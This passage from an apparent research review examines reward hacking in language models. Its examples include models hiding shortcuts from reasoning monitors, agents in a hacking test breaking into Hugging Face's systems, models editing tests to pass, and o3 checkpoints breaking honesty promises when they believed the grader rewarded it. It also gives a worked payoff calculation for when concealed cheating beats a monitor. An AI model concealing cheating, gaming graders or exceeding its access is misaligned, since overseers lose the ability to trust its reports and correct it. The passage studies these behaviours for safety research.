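They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models enough of the story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

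The missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell during training. This conflicts with their summary, which attributes the original result entirely to the missing text. However, the original fall was small, and it matters more that the model learned to answer correctly only when it had the story.

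Wen and colleagues argue that the reward model's limited view is realistic, since people with little time can't check long documents either. That is a reasonable argument for using a poorly informed grader, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question should be given only the start of the story.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment. The measured increases in human approval therefore still stand, but in the reading task they came from a model that mostly had to guess. The task-specific experiment has the same problem, because it used the same kind of reward model, which wasn't given the story.

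The programming result is more convincing because the code truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions and the reward clearly did not cover the harder tests. A limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to check, which could explain part of the effect. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused at least part of the problem.

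### A penalty on what the model wrote

An accident at Google shows more directly how a model adapts to what its grader can see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on that model. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

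Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty changed the model's wording a lot but had much less effect on how often it mentioned a shortcut.

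In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model's use of these words stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very probably caused the decline. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts.

The model lost reward for taking a shortcut only when it discussed the shortcut in its reasoning. It could therefore avoid the penalty by leaving out the discussion, without learning to solve the task properly. Leaving it out also made the remaining shortcuts harder to find, because anyone monitoring the reasoning would have had less evidence of them.

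### When concealment pays

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) worked out when a penalty stops a model from cheating and when it leads the model to cheat less visibly. In the paper's model of training, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that a monitor catches less often, or report that a task is impossible. Successful work and undetected cheating both earn a reward of 1, and the penalty removes that reward when the monitor detects cheating.

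Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating. Cheating costs 0.05 in effort, and concealing it costs another 0.05. The average payoffs are then:

- open cheating: 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05
- concealed cheating: 1 − 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.50

Without the penalty, open cheating would have earned 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.90, so there would have been no reason to hide it. In general, the penalty makes concealed cheating earn more than open cheating whenever the difference between their detection rates is greater than the reward lost by hiding.

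Whether the agent cheats at all depends on how likely it is to succeed honestly. If the effort of honest work subtracts 0.2 from the reward, the agent gets 0.8 on a task it can solve, and the penalty is enough to deter cheating. If a task has a 50% chance of being impossible and the agent loses nothing by giving up, honest work yields only 0.4 on average, which is less than concealed cheating yields. Concealed cheating becomes the better choice once the chance that the task is impossible exceeds 37.5%. To deter it on tasks that are certainly impossible, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it.

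This agrees with the reading experiment, where most questions were impossible to answer from the text provided. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents also disguised the commands they had run, but Hochberg notes that this doesn't establish that training against a monitor had taught them to do so.

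Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that the usual remedies may not be enough. Training with a better monitor still rewards whatever the monitor misses. Separate training in good behavior can teach a model to follow the rules only when it recognizes that kind of training.

Other remedies change what the model gains from cheating. In Hochberg's analysis, fixing the flaw that makes cheating possible removes the incentive to cheat, even if the cheating would have gone undetected. Developers can also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example above, this reward would have to exceed 0.5 to be worth more than concealed cheating, and developers would have to check some reports to discourage false ones. A reward for "I can't tell from this text" might also have helped the reading models.

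Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose a different remedy in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor catches a model cheating, their method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. The method prevented some cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, presumably because different ways of cheating use some of the same internal mechanisms. The experiments used small models and simple monitors.

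### Exploiting biases from a list

In these cases, a model could pick up a grader's mistakes one at a time. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model could learn the general habit of exploiting its grader. They trained a language model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and tested it on others they had held out. The model exploited those too, although it had never been rewarded for doing so.

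A model that had learned only separate habits would have had no reason to exploit the held-out biases. But the team gave the model descriptions of all the biases, including the held-out ones, and deliberately trained it to exploit such biases. In ordinary training, a model would have to work out its grader's mistakes from the rewards. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply what it knows about a grader's errors, but not that training will lead it to discover them.

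Some evidence suggests that models learn about their graders without such help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's activations that the model was representing a grader, even when neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders became more common during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward.

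The lower reward suggests that Fable 5 was using what it had learned. It may have been exploiting errors, but knowing the grader could also help a model present a correct answer in the expected format.

### Whether the concept of truth survives

Some people expect training to do less damage, because a pretrained model already has a strong concept of what is true or good. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that early in training, a model won't have a detailed picture of how its raters work. Simple ideas such as "don't hurt people" are easier to learn at that stage and may still influence the model later. The same could be true of "give the right answer".

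The other participant replies that a model can have a concept without acting on it. It might have an accurate concept of human happiness and still act to get high ratings, because training rewards high ratings wherever the two differ.

Experiments support the first half of the optimistic view, that the concept survives. Pandey's classifier for false statements worked equally well before and after training changed how often Mistral agreed with mistaken users. In the weak-to-strong experiments, fine-tuning a stronger model on a weaker model's labels made right answers easier to read from the stronger model's activations, even though it copied some of the weaker model's mistakes. Both results also support the reply, because these models didn't always give the answer their activations indicated.

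The corrected reading experiment is better evidence about behavior. An ordinary reward model, trained on general human preferences rather than correctness, was enough to raise accuracy by 23 points once the model being trained could find the answer in the text. The reward model must have had biases, but giving true answers was apparently an easier way to get a high reward than exploiting those biases.

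Internal signals of truth may become less reliable when developers train against them. Hochberg analyzed 266 published training runs using probes that test a model's activations for signs of a problem. Some trained models scored low on the probes although their outputs still had problems. Scoring the same outputs with representations that training hadn't changed revealed some of the problems the first score had missed.

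These results do not show how much changes during the long reinforcement-learning runs that produce today's strongest models. Measuring that requires a test in which following the grader and doing the right thing lead to different behavior.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to build such a test is to keep the task the same and change only what the model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this as follows:

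1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained the first copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one behavior and users prefer the opposite.
3. They trained the second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

The documents described what people and graders wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate that behavior. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but models sometimes recognized this as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

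The opposing preference is necessary because, in the team's early experiments, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's preference might then have been trying to serve its users.

Most of the tests concerned harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

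The method also detected models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Swapping the preferences changed how often OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points in an ordinary version of the model and 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the change was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the cheating one. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that.

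The most important results come from four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. The results changed much less during training when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the shift toward the grader wasn't just a result of later versions absorbing documents better.

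The team then replaced coding style with honesty. To finish a task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then break the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
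|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behavior. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

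This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. But the evidence comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the released o3 had further training. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the team didn't measure. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest than before, probably because they mentioned honesty so often.

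### A version of the test for wrong labels

In the documents Højmark and colleagues used, the grader conflicts with what other people want. Testing whether a model tracks the truth would require documents in which the grader is wrong about the facts.

The function that averages a sensor's last n readings could serve as an example. It crashes when n is zero, and it gives the wrong average when there are too few readings. One copy of the model would train on documents stating that graders mark reports of wrong averages as false alarms. The other would train on documents stating that graders reward such reports. The two kinds of model should then report different numbers of bugs:

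| | Believes graders reject reports of wrong averages | Believes graders reward them |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking model | 2 | 2 |
| Grader-modelling model | 1 | 2 |

The documents would have to avoid suggesting that the graders are right. Otherwise a truth-tracking model might conclude that the function calculates the average correctly and report only one bug. Experimenters could check this by asking each copy for the average of 10 and 20 when n is 4. If it answers 15, it can still tell that the function's answer of 7.5 is wrong.

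This test would measure what a model does when it already knows about a grader's mistake. To see whether a model can discover the mistake from rewards, developers could skip the documents and train it on the senior reviewer's bug counts, which leave out wrong averages. If the model stopped reporting wrong averages, it might have come to believe that they aren't bugs, or it might have learned that reporting them lowers its reward. To find out which, the developers could then train it on documents about a new grader that counts every bug. The documents wouldn't describe any bugs. If the model started reporting wrong averages again, it had probably still recognized them as bugs and left them out to match the old grader.
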